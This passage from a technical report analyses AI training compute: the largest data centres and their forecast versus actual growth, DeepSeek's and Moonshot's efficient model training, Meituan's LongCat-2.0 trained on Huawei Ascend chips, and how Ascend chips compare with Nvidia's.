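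Buildings 100 kilometres apart exceed Epoch AI's usual 10-kilometre limit for one data centre, so the Prometheus in its rankings may be smaller than the one Meta can train on. It is unclear whether Muse Wonder's run used those longer links, because Lee and colleagues describe the network and the run separately.

According to Epoch AI, training across campuses is uncommon and has so far been demonstrated only below frontier scale. One practical obstacle is that a run has to stop or adapt when any of its sites loses power or its connection. Another is that sites with different chips are hard to synchronize.

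A limit on the length of training runs may make the effort more attractive. Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and calculated that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who waited would have better chips and methods. If those trends continue, developers will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, a larger run needs more chips, and the largest single site may not have enough.

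### Google's many mid-sized sites

Google has not held the record since August 2024, but it may have the most computing capacity across all its sites. The fourteen Google sites in Epoch AI's June 2026 data had a total of about 1.8 million H100e at the end of that month, when Colossus 2 had 1.1 million. Google's largest site, at Pryor, Oklahoma, had only 310,000 then and has since grown to 637,000.

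Several of Google's sites are close together. Omaha and Papillion in Nebraska and Council Bluffs in Iowa had about 380,000 H100e between them in mid-2026, and Lincoln, some 80 kilometres away, had 130,000 more. Linked together, the four would have made a cluster of about 510,000 H100e, two-thirds the size of Prometheus. Google's sites near Columbus, Ohio, have a similar total. This doesn't show that Google trains models across these sites. Epoch AI is sometimes guessing when it lists Google DeepMind as the user, and Google also needs TPUs to serve its products and cloud customers. Even so, a ranking by largest site puts Google well below its real position.

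The same ranking understates Anthropic, which uses Trainium chips at New Carlisle, TPUs at Lake Mariner and Nvidia GPUs rented from SpaceX. These chips differ in speed, memory and software, so combining them in one synchronous run would be much harder than joining sites with identical chips. Separate sites are well suited to separate jobs, such as serving users, running experiments and generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

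### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

In June 2026 Epoch AI forecast that no site would have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected Google's site at Goodnight, Texas, to reach 2.0 million H100e in October 2027, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa to reach 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Growth of 3.3 times a year would require about 4 million in October 2027 and 5.3 million in January 2028, so these sites would be somewhat below the trend even if they stayed on schedule.

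Epoch AI based the forecast on a review of known projects that could plausibly take the record. It assumed that it had missed no important site and that existing sites would expand roughly as planned. It also had to guess which chips would go into buildings that do not yet exist.

That last guess matters a lot. On 30 October Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100e to 2.25 million. The revised plan has about 197,000 Rubin GPUs and 202,000 Blackwell Ultras. The Rubins supply more than three-quarters of the total because each counts as 8.8 H100s when compared by 8-bit speed. If they were compared by 16-bit speed, each would count as only four, and Cedar Rapids would have about 1.3 million H100e, less than Colossus 2 has today.

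Meta expects Rubin to deliver only 10 to 20% better performance per watt than Blackwell Ultra, according to Hardwareluxx, while the racks' 8-bit peak speeds and power draw imply nearly three times Blackwell Ultra's performance per watt. Much of the jump in the forecast for late 2027 could therefore be in rated speed, with a smaller gain in training speed.

SpaceX could also exceed the forecast. Colossus 2 has already grown by a third since the forecast was made. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime* reports that Musk is "highly confident" of building 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and that analysts have counted 9 gigawatts of potential capacity at the company's sites. A tenth of the 10 gigawatts would add well over a million H100e to a single campus. The same analysts note that SpaceX starts construction before it knows how it will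 power a site, which makes the dates hard to predict.

### How the earlier forecasts turned out

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast when five sites would reach one gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead. The table compares those forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power, multiplied by its standard overhead factor (1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and 1.4 for the others) to give total facility power.

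| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Estimated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | about 760 MW in November 2026 |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | about 810 MW in November 2026 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

Three sites were two to four months late, and two have yet to arrive. The higher allowance would not change the result for Atlanta or Prometheus.

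Forecasts of computing capacity were more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful site of 2026 with 1.4 million H100e, and its latest estimate is 1.475 million. It expected Fairwater Wisconsin's first phase in March 2026, and the site opened in April. But the site's expected completion has slipped from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

Some of the June 2026 forecasts have also already proved too early. Prometheus was due to reach a million H100e in October, and Cedar Rapids about 990,000 in mid-November. At the end of November, Prometheus had 770,000, and Cedar Rapids was not among the five largest sites. Epoch AI itself considers delays more likely than early completion. The first site clearly larger than today's Colossus 2 is forecast for late 2027. A delay of two to four months, like those at New Carlisle and Abilene, would push it into early 2028, unless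 SpaceX builds such a site sooner.

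## DeepSeek and Moonshot: strong models trained on far less compute

Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have trained strong models with a small fraction of the compute at the American sites. DeepSeek, owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024 after a final training run on 2,048 GPUs. By then xAI was running 100,000 GPUs in Memphis. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

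### The 57-day run

DeepSeek used H800s, the variant of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. Chinese buyers got about 116,000 of them in the year before the US banned their sale, ChinaTalk estimates, so V3's cluster took under 2% of the supply. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the GPU time as follows. (The days follow from dividing the hours by 2,048 GPUs.)

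| Stage | GPU-hours | Days | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | 54 | $5.33 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | 2.4 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.1 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 57 | $5.58 million |

DeepSeek trained V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model uses 37 billion of those parameters for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's total.

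Llama 3's largest model is a closer comparison, because Meta trained it in the same year on chips with nearly the same arithmetic speed. It took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Dividing each model's FLOP by its GPU time gives almost the same speed for both runs, about 340 trillion operations a second per GPU, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. V3 therefore needed fewer GPU-hours because its training took far fewer operations.

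### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek calculated its famous cost figure for V3 by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. In the same passage, it stated that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of training R1, the reasoning model whose outputs V3 learned from.

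The experiments could cost several times as much as the final run. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, suggests that a final run may account for a fifth or less of a programme's total compute. If V3's was a fifth, the whole programme used about 14 million GPU-hours, which would cost $28 million at DeepSeek's price and take 2,048 GPUs more than nine months.

Buying the 2,048 GPUs would cost even more, about $72 million at about $35,000 each, a price derived from Pilz and colleagues' hardware estimate for Colossus.

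V3's $5.6 million figure is comparable to the $63 million that SemiAnalysis estimated for GPT-4, because both multiply chip-hours by a rental price. By that measure, GPT-4 cost about 11 times as much as V3. Using the $800 million purchase price of GPT-4's hardware instead would overstate the gap more than tenfold.

### An earlier cluster of 10,000 GPUs

DeepSeek's engineers had already worked with many more chips. Their earlier cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, has 10,000 A100s and dates from 2021, two years before DeepSeek's founding and a year before the US restricted sales of the A100 to China. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024) describes how they built it for about half the price of Nvidia's standard design.

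DeepSeek used the cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot, which ran at about 83% of the speed of the version in Nvidia's own servers. Each server of eight GPUs had one network card, compared with nine in Nvidia's. DeepSeek split the cluster into two zones of about 600 servers each, joined by a few links, rather than building one large network, and its scheduler allowed only one job at a time to span both. The design needed 122 switches instead of 1,320. The network cost less than a tenth as much as Nvidia's, and each server drew 40% less power.

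The design suited the models of 2021, most of which had under a billion parameters and needed little communication between GPUs. When large language models arrived, the engineers added fast bridges between pairs of GPUs. They also wrote a library that averages gradients on the servers' CPUs while the GPUs keep computing.

Measured in H100 equivalents, Fire-Flyer 2 is larger than the cluster that trained V3, at about 3,200 compared with 2,048. But the V3 cluster's H800s have much better links for a mixture-of-experts model, and they can compute with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which Fire-Flyer 2's A100s can't.

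### Fewer operations for each token

Most of V3's compute savings come from its mixture-of-experts design. Only 5.5% of its parameters are active for any token, compared with a reported 16% for GPT-4 and 100% for Llama 3. At each layer, V3's router picks eight small experts for each token, in addition to the shared experts that every token uses.

Routers tend to favour a few experts, which overloads the GPUs that hold them, leaves other GPUs idle, and means the remaining experts learn little. Developers usually correct this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable bias to each expert's routing score. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight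 their outputs get.

V3 also learns to predict more than one token ahead at each position, which may extract more from the same text.

Compressed attention mainly saves memory when the model serves users. To write each new token, a language model refers back to all the earlier ones, and it normally keeps two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each. With long texts, these fill the GPU's memory. V3 instead stores one much shorter list per token and rebuilds the keys and values from it when needed.

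DeepSeek took this further in V4, released as a preview in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers merge the entries for every four tokens into one and then consult only the most relevant merged entries, while other layers merge the entries for every 128 tokens. On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much stored data as its predecessor, V3.2, despite having more active parameters.

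### 8-bit arithmetic on chips with slow links

DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic in 8-bit numbers for speed, but these cover a narrow range. Developers usually scale a whole table of numbers so that the largest one fits, so a single extreme value ruins the precision of the rest. DeepSeek scales small groups separately, 128 numbers at a time for the data passing through the model, which limits the effect of an extreme value to its own group.

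The H800 also rounded too much when adding up results, and in one of DeepSeek's tests the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's engineers fixed this by moving partial sums into 32-bit storage after every 128 elements. They kept the most sensitive steps, including attention and the router, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

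The slow links were a harder problem. V3's experts are spread over groups of 64 GPUs in eight servers, so at every layer each token's data has to travel to its experts and back. Without any changes, this traffic would have taken about as long as the computing. DeepSeek reduced it by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. The data crosses the cluster's network once to reach each of those servers, then moves to the right GPUs over the server's internal links, which are about three times as fast.

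DeepSeek then overlapped the remaining communication with computing. Its version of pipeline parallelism, DualPipe, feeds batches of text in from both ends of the pipeline at once, so each GPU always has two jobs. While the GPU computes for one, it sends and receives data for the other. A fixed share of each GPU's processing units is reserved for moving data.

This is why V3 could match Llama 3's utilisation on weaker chips, with a type of model that requires much more communication between them. DeepSeek later turned the method into a rule for chip designers. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and extra bandwidth brings little. By this rule, a chip with the H100's 8-bit speed needs about 320 gigabytes per second to run at full speed. V3's H800s had only 160 inside the server and 50 between servers, but they needed less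 because they averaged about 17% of their 8-bit peak.

### V4 and Huawei's chips

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. That took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times V3's total and less than half of GPT-4's. The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At V3's speed, 2,048 H800s would have needed 160 days to train V4-Pro, so DeepSeek probably used a larger cluster. V3's pre-training ran without any rollbacks to earlier checkpoints, but V4's was unstable, and the engineers had to roll back before they found a lasting fix. V4's training therefore used more compute than the formula gives.

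V4 is also the first major model DeepSeek adapted for Huawei's Ascend chips, but how much those chips contributed to its training is not publicly known (Quartz, 2026). Huawei said its chips did some of the training, according to The Jakarta Post's *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (2026). In Baptista's Reuters report, Huawei claimed only that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model. Huawei's engineers described their support for V4 as being for inference, and the South China Morning Post noted that China's leading models still depend on US chips for training.

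"Training" could mean pre-training or any of the lighter stages after it. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Much of this work is generating and scoring answers, which resembles inference and suits Huawei's Ascend chips better than pre-training does. Cunningham concludes that these chips could plausibly have handled much of V4's post-training, but that there is no evidence they were used for pre-training.

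Separately, a group including Huawei announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameter models*. Those researchers worked on a model DeepSeek had already finished, so their announcement isn't evidence of how DeepSeek made V4.

### The leaked investor meeting

The most specific figures on DeepSeek's fleet come from a purported transcript that leaked online in July 2026. Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, had answered investors' questions for about four hours during its first outside funding round.

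Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the leaked minutes when Zhang described them for the Chinese news service Yicai in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Fan and Li (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified them either. But Fan and Li's sources said that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. That suggests the meeting took place and the leak is at least partly accurate, though individual numbers could still be wrong.

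According to the transcript, Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000 accelerators, which Liang equated with about 4,000 Nvidia B-series (Blackwell) GPUs. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* identifies the Huawei chips as Ascend 950s. If Liang's ratio is right, they equal about 10,000 H100e.

Cunningham tested the four-to-one ratio and found it about right for inference, where memory speed matters most. On peak arithmetic, he gets 4.5 to 5.1 Ascend 950s per Blackwell, so 16,000 of them would match 3,100 to 3,600 Blackwells. For training, he estimates eight to ten per Blackwell, because large Ascend clusters lose more time to communication and failures. The allotment would then be equivalent to 1,600 to 2,000 Blackwells.

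The minutes Zhang saw also put DeepSeek's total computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series GPUs, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. It is unclear whether that total includes the Huawei chips. If most of the hardware was that new, DeepSeek probably pre-trained V4 before it arrived.

According to Liang, DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese chip industry. He reportedly said that larger Chinese internet companies need Huawei's chips more, since DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips".

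### Kimi K3: a GPT-4-sized run, if the token count is right

Moonshot AI is a Chinese start-up that makes the Kimi models. Its *Kimi K3* (2026) presents K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), about 104 billion of these are active for each token, twice as many as in V4-Pro.

Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained K3 on. Cunningham therefore borrows the 35 trillion tokens that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, reported for its own model, LongCat-2.0. The calculation is then:

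**6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

Cunningham's published figure from the same inputs is slightly higher, at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The token count is a much larger source of uncertainty than this difference, because it comes from a different company's model. Moonshot's published count for K3's predecessor was much lower, at 15.5 trillion according to *Kimi K2* (2025). With that count, K3 would have taken only about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each additional 10 trillion tokens would add about 6 × 10²⁴. V4-Pro's 33 trillion makes 35 trillion a reasonable guess for a Chinese model of 2026, but K3's real total could easily be half or one and a half times the estimate.

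K3's pre-training used 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4's did four years earlier. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do it in 73 days at 35% utilisation. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's claim that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, measured by how much the model improved for a given amount of compute. Moonshot attributed the gain to changes to attention, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training methods.

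The table puts these runs beside GPT-4 and Grok 4.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Grok 4's total is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (leaked figures) | 280 billion | 13 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 23× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 150× |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 170× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 52× |
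| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 23× |
| Grok 4 | not published | not published | 5 × 10²⁶ | |

The last column makes the gap look larger than it is, because Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 includes reinforcement learning, while the Chinese figures cover only pre-training. If Grok 4's pre-training took about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it used around 15 times as much compute as K3's.

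### Whether large clusters are unnecessary

V3 showed that a developer can train a strong model on about 2,000 GPUs in two months. That does not make big clusters a waste of money, and DeepSeek's own engineers did not think they were. In the 2024 paper on Fire-Flyer 2, An and colleagues wrote that researchers often need to train several models at once, so a cluster should have at least tens of thousands of GPUs.

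Serving users takes many more chips than training. Cunningham estimates from DeepSeek's revenue and prices that its business customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chatbot. The 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion a day if they mostly ran the small V4-Flash, but only 3 to 5 trillion if they all ran V4-Pro. Even with mostly V4-Flash, serving 10 trillion tokens a day would occupy well over half of the chips. By comparison, 20,000 H100s could finish V4-Pro's pre-training in about 16 days.

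American labs can also use DeepSeek's methods, most of which it published. GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture-of-experts model two years before V3, and Nvidia now says leading developers have converged on that design for pre-training. Nvidia's engineers have run V3's architecture on 256 GB300s at 1,648 trillion operations a second per GPU, nearly five times what DeepSeek got from each H800. At that speed, 2,048 GB300s would repeat V3's pre-training in about 11 days. If every developer becomes 11 times as efficient, a developer with 20 times as many chips as another can still do 20 times as much training.

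The claim holds only for developers that are content to be somewhat behind. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from developing models near the frontier, since better methods can partly replace better chips. V4-Flash is further evidence. DeepSeek released an updated version in July 2026 with the same architecture and size, and says that extra post-training alone made it substantially better than the preview of V4-Pro on several coding and agent tests. Its pre-training took about a ninth of GPT-4's compute, although its post-training compute is unknown.

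Liang appears to want more chips. Zhang reports him saying that every difference between Chinese and American AI, including talent, comes down to computing resources, and that DeepSeek gets comparable results with about a twentieth of the US labs' compute. In The Low Down's translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), he says he sees no ceiling to the gains from making language models larger. He was asking investors for money at the time, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage. But Fan and Li report that DeepSeek does want new funds partly to expand its computing capacity.

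Liang also told investors that the largest models today have roughly 800 billion active parameters, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding on compute. No US lab has confirmed that size. Pre-training alone for such a model on 33 trillion tokens, the number used for V4-Pro, would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or nearly nine months on 20,000 H100s at 35% utilisation.

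## Training on Chinese chips: Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and Huawei's Horinger data centre

On 30 June 2026 the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on Chinese chips, using more than 50,000 of them for pre-training. Earlier Chinese work on domestic chips mostly covered post-training and inference. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep Nvidia hardware for their most important runs.

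### The compute and the chips

According to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model's page on the download site Hugging Face, the model uses about 48 billion parameters per token and trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

**6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

That is almost the same as V4-Pro's pre-training and a little under half of GPT-4's. The 48 billion is an average, and the active count ranges from 33 billion to 56 billion. Some of LongCat-2.0's experts pass the token on unchanged, so a token takes less compute when the router picks them.

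Meituan hasn't named its chip supplier, but it said it used HCCL, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's NCCL library (Shen, 2026, *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*). The chips are therefore almost certainly Huawei Ascends.

Meituan said that memory was the main bottleneck and that its chips had less of it than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham therefore ruled out Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and the newer 950 series, which has 112 to 144. That left the older Ascend 910B, with 64 gigabytes, or a similar Chinese chip.

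The clue is weaker than it looks, because a 910C consists of two processor dies with 64 gigabytes each. This is part of the reason many Chinese observers think Meituan used 910Cs, according to XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*. Meituan also grouped its machines into "superpods" of up to 48. At eight chips per machine, that is 384 chips, the same number as in Huawei's 910C-based CloudMatrix 384 system. Meituan may therefore have counted each die as a chip, in which case it had about 25,000 910Cs.

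The two readings give the cluster about the same capacity because a 910C is roughly two 910Bs in one package. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's output imply that a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100, so the cluster had a capacity of about 20,000 H100e, or 1.3% of Colossus 2's. Meituan's blog mentions "tens of thousands" of superpods, but eesel AI's *LongCat 2.0* points out that this can't be true if the cluster had about 50,000 chips.

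### How long the run took

Cunningham estimated about 33 days by assuming 30% utilisation, which Huawei reported for a carefully tuned run on about 6,000 Ascends, and an effective training time of 40 to 75%.

A 910B-class die has a 16-bit peak of about 390 trillion FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, 50,000 of them deliver 5.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and would finish training LongCat-2.0 in about 20 days if they ran without interruption. With an effective training time of 60%, the run would take 33 days, and Cunningham's range gives 27 to 50 days.

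Meituan's own statements fit this. Meituan said the run took "more than a month", according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a browser company's summary of Meituan's engineering notes. It also claimed a steady throughput of over a trillion tokens a day, according to 杨 (2026), *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. At a trillion tokens a day, 35 trillion tokens would take 35 days.

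At a trillion tokens a day, the cluster did 3.3 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP/s, or 67 trillion per chip, which is 17% of the chip's peak. DeepSeek got 35% from its H800s and Meta about 41% from its H100s. Meituan probably didn't use 50,000 complete 910Cs, because its share would then be under 9%.

XYZ Labs reports that utilisation was above 30%. Both figures can be right if the cluster lost about two-fifths of its time to stoppages, but a "steady" throughput would normally exclude them. Actual throughput may have been well above a trillion tokens a day, or Meituan may count arithmetic that the formula omits, such as part of attention.

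Meituan hasn't published enough to settle this. It gives no exact run length, failure rate or time lost to restarts. It says it cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% and raised utilisation 1.5-fold, but doesn't give the starting figures. For Meituan's previous model, *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) reports training on 20 trillion tokens in 30 days, with the cluster available 98.48% of the time. If LongCat-2.0 ran as reliably, a 35-day run would imply utilisation of only about 17%.

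### Designing around small memory

To save memory, Meituan's engineers divided the optimiser's data (the running statistics that guide each parameter update) among the chips. They also discarded some intermediate results and recomputed them when needed, and moved data off a chip automatically when its memory ran out.

Meituan's engineers split the work across chips in six ways. Five are familiar: by layer, within a layer, by expert, by position in the text and by batch. The sixth divides a table of 135 billion parameters that stores learned entries for sequences of up to five tokens. The table takes up memory but adds few FLOP, because looking up an entry requires very little arithmetic. The engineers chose the table over more experts because about 97% of the model is already inactive for any one token, and another 135 billion parameters of experts made almost no difference.

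Meituan also adapted DeepSeek's sparse attention so that the chip reads more of the selected data from neighbouring places in memory, which is faster than reading scattered data. During inference, pairs of adjacent layers share one selection of tokens, because they mostly attend to the same ones.

Meituan says the superpods raised pre-training throughput by about 30%. To catch silent data corruption, its engineers made the chips' operations deterministic, so that the same input always gives exactly the same output and any difference reveals a fault. They also added checks for flipped bits in memory. Meituan reports no rollbacks and no unrecoverable jumps in the training error, whereas DeepSeek had to roll back V4. The run could still have stopped often for hardware problems, because Meituan's claim covers only the learning process.

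### How good LongCat-2.0 is

The table shows some of the scores that Meituan published.

| Benchmark | LongCat-2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 59.5 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.8 | 70.7 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 79.9 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.9 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
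| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 81.8 | 90.0 | 79.5 | 75.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.0 | 96.1 | 95.0 | 86.0 |

LongCat-2.0 was close to the leading American models of mid-2026 in coding and usually behind them in science and search. Meituan tested its own model and copied many of the rivals' scores from their developers' reports, so small differences are not reliable. LongCat-2.0 ranked lower on third-party benchmarks, around Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Cunningham.

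Reuters' *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that LongCat-2.0 also became one of the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But it was running there as a free, anonymous preview, which would attract users to any decent model.

### Huawei's Horinger site

Meituan hasn't said where its cluster is. Epoch AI has estimates for several Chinese sites, including Huawei's own site near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has had 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power since August 2026. That was about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity in the same month and is 5.5% of the latest estimate for Colossus 2.

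| Date | Building that opened | Site total, H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 (projected) | Building 2 | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Huawei began clearing the land in October 2023, so the first building took 20 months. xAI reached 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2 about 16 months after buying its warehouse.

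Epoch AI dates the openings from satellite images, in which spinning cooling fans appear as coloured smears. Building 4 had its cooling towers by March 2026, but the analysts saw no water vapour above them and a crane was still over the roof, so they did not count the building as open until May. For Building 2, they took a September notice of completion from the local government and added three months for server installation.

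The 2028 figure rests on more assumptions. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI multiplies this by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district, and counts each chip as about half an H100. This adds roughly 38,000 H100e. One report suggests that Huawei could eventually put up as many as 50 buildings, but Epoch AI considers this unconfirmed.

If Huawei used every chip at Horinger for one training run and got the same 17% of peak performance as Meituan, it could do about 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is ten times the training compute of LongCat-2.0 and a fifth of Grok 4's. Nothing published shows that Huawei runs the site that way.

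### Zhangbei and a larger Ascend site

Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, was the best-known in China. Epoch AI's June 2026 data put it at 130,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, updated on 14 July, cut that to 32,000 and identified the chips as Nvidia H20s. Reaching 32,000 H100e would take more than 200,000 H20s, which have fast memory and are probably more useful for inference than the H100e figure suggests.

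Another Ascend campus in Inner Mongolia is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists it at 123,000 H100e, all from Ascend 910Cs, with ByteDance as a possible owner and user. VNET, the data centre company that runs the campus, has described it as oriented to large language models.

| Site | Chips | H100e | IT power | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 221 MW | 557 |
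| Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | 476 |
| Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 169 MW | 189 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia Blackwell | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,184 |

The Ascend sites get less than half as much computing capacity from each megawatt as Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that Bayin Ulanqab will have 388,000 H100e on 700 megawatts in the third quarter of 2027, about as much as the world's largest site had in October 2025.

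### How many Ascends equal one GB300

The four-to-one ratio that DeepSeek's founder gave is about right for inference but not for training. The table gives a task-by-task comparison of Nvidia's GB300 and the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's newest chip with the fastest memory.

| Measure | Ascends per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and speed | about 2 |
| Peak arithmetic, 8-bit | about 5 |
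| Peak arithmetic, 4-bit | about 7 |
| Inference in practice | 3 to 5 |
| Training in practice | 8 to 10 |

Inference does little arithmetic on each byte the chip reads from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast it runs. Huawei is closest to Nvidia on memory speed, with 4 terabytes a second against 8. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT also uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, while the older 910C uses about three times as much.

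In training, the chip processes long stretches of text at once and does far more arithmetic for each byte it reads, so its peak speed and the links between chips matter more.

The GB300's peak speed is about five times the 950DT's, and the rest of the gap comes from how much of its peak each chip uses. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs would need 49 days for a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, his figure for Kimi K3. That works out at 113 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 11% of the 8-bit peak. Nvidia's engineers got 1,060 trillion FLOP/s from each GB300 in their 12,288-chip test, which is 21% of its 8-bit peak and about nine times the estimate for the 950DT.

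LongCat-2.0 provides a check on this from a real training run. If Meituan's chips were halves of a 910C, each full 910C delivered about 134 trillion FLOP/s, an eighth of what Nvidia got from a GB300. If they were the older 910Bs, each delivered a sixteenth as much as a GB300. Nvidia's test cluster did about four times as much useful arithmetic as Meituan's with a quarter as many chips. The comparison somewhat favours Nvidia, because its figure comes from a short test.

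Some of the shortfall comes from software. Huawei's CANN is years behind CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent programming platform, according to Epoch AI. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. CANN could improve quickly if Chinese labs train more on Ascends, since heavy users find the bottlenecks. Unlike earlier Ascends, the 950 also supports the style of parallel programming that CUDA uses.

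Huawei's lower price narrows the gap further. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's chip. At those prices, a dollar buys the same memory speed from either company but 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic from Nvidia.

### Linking 384 chips

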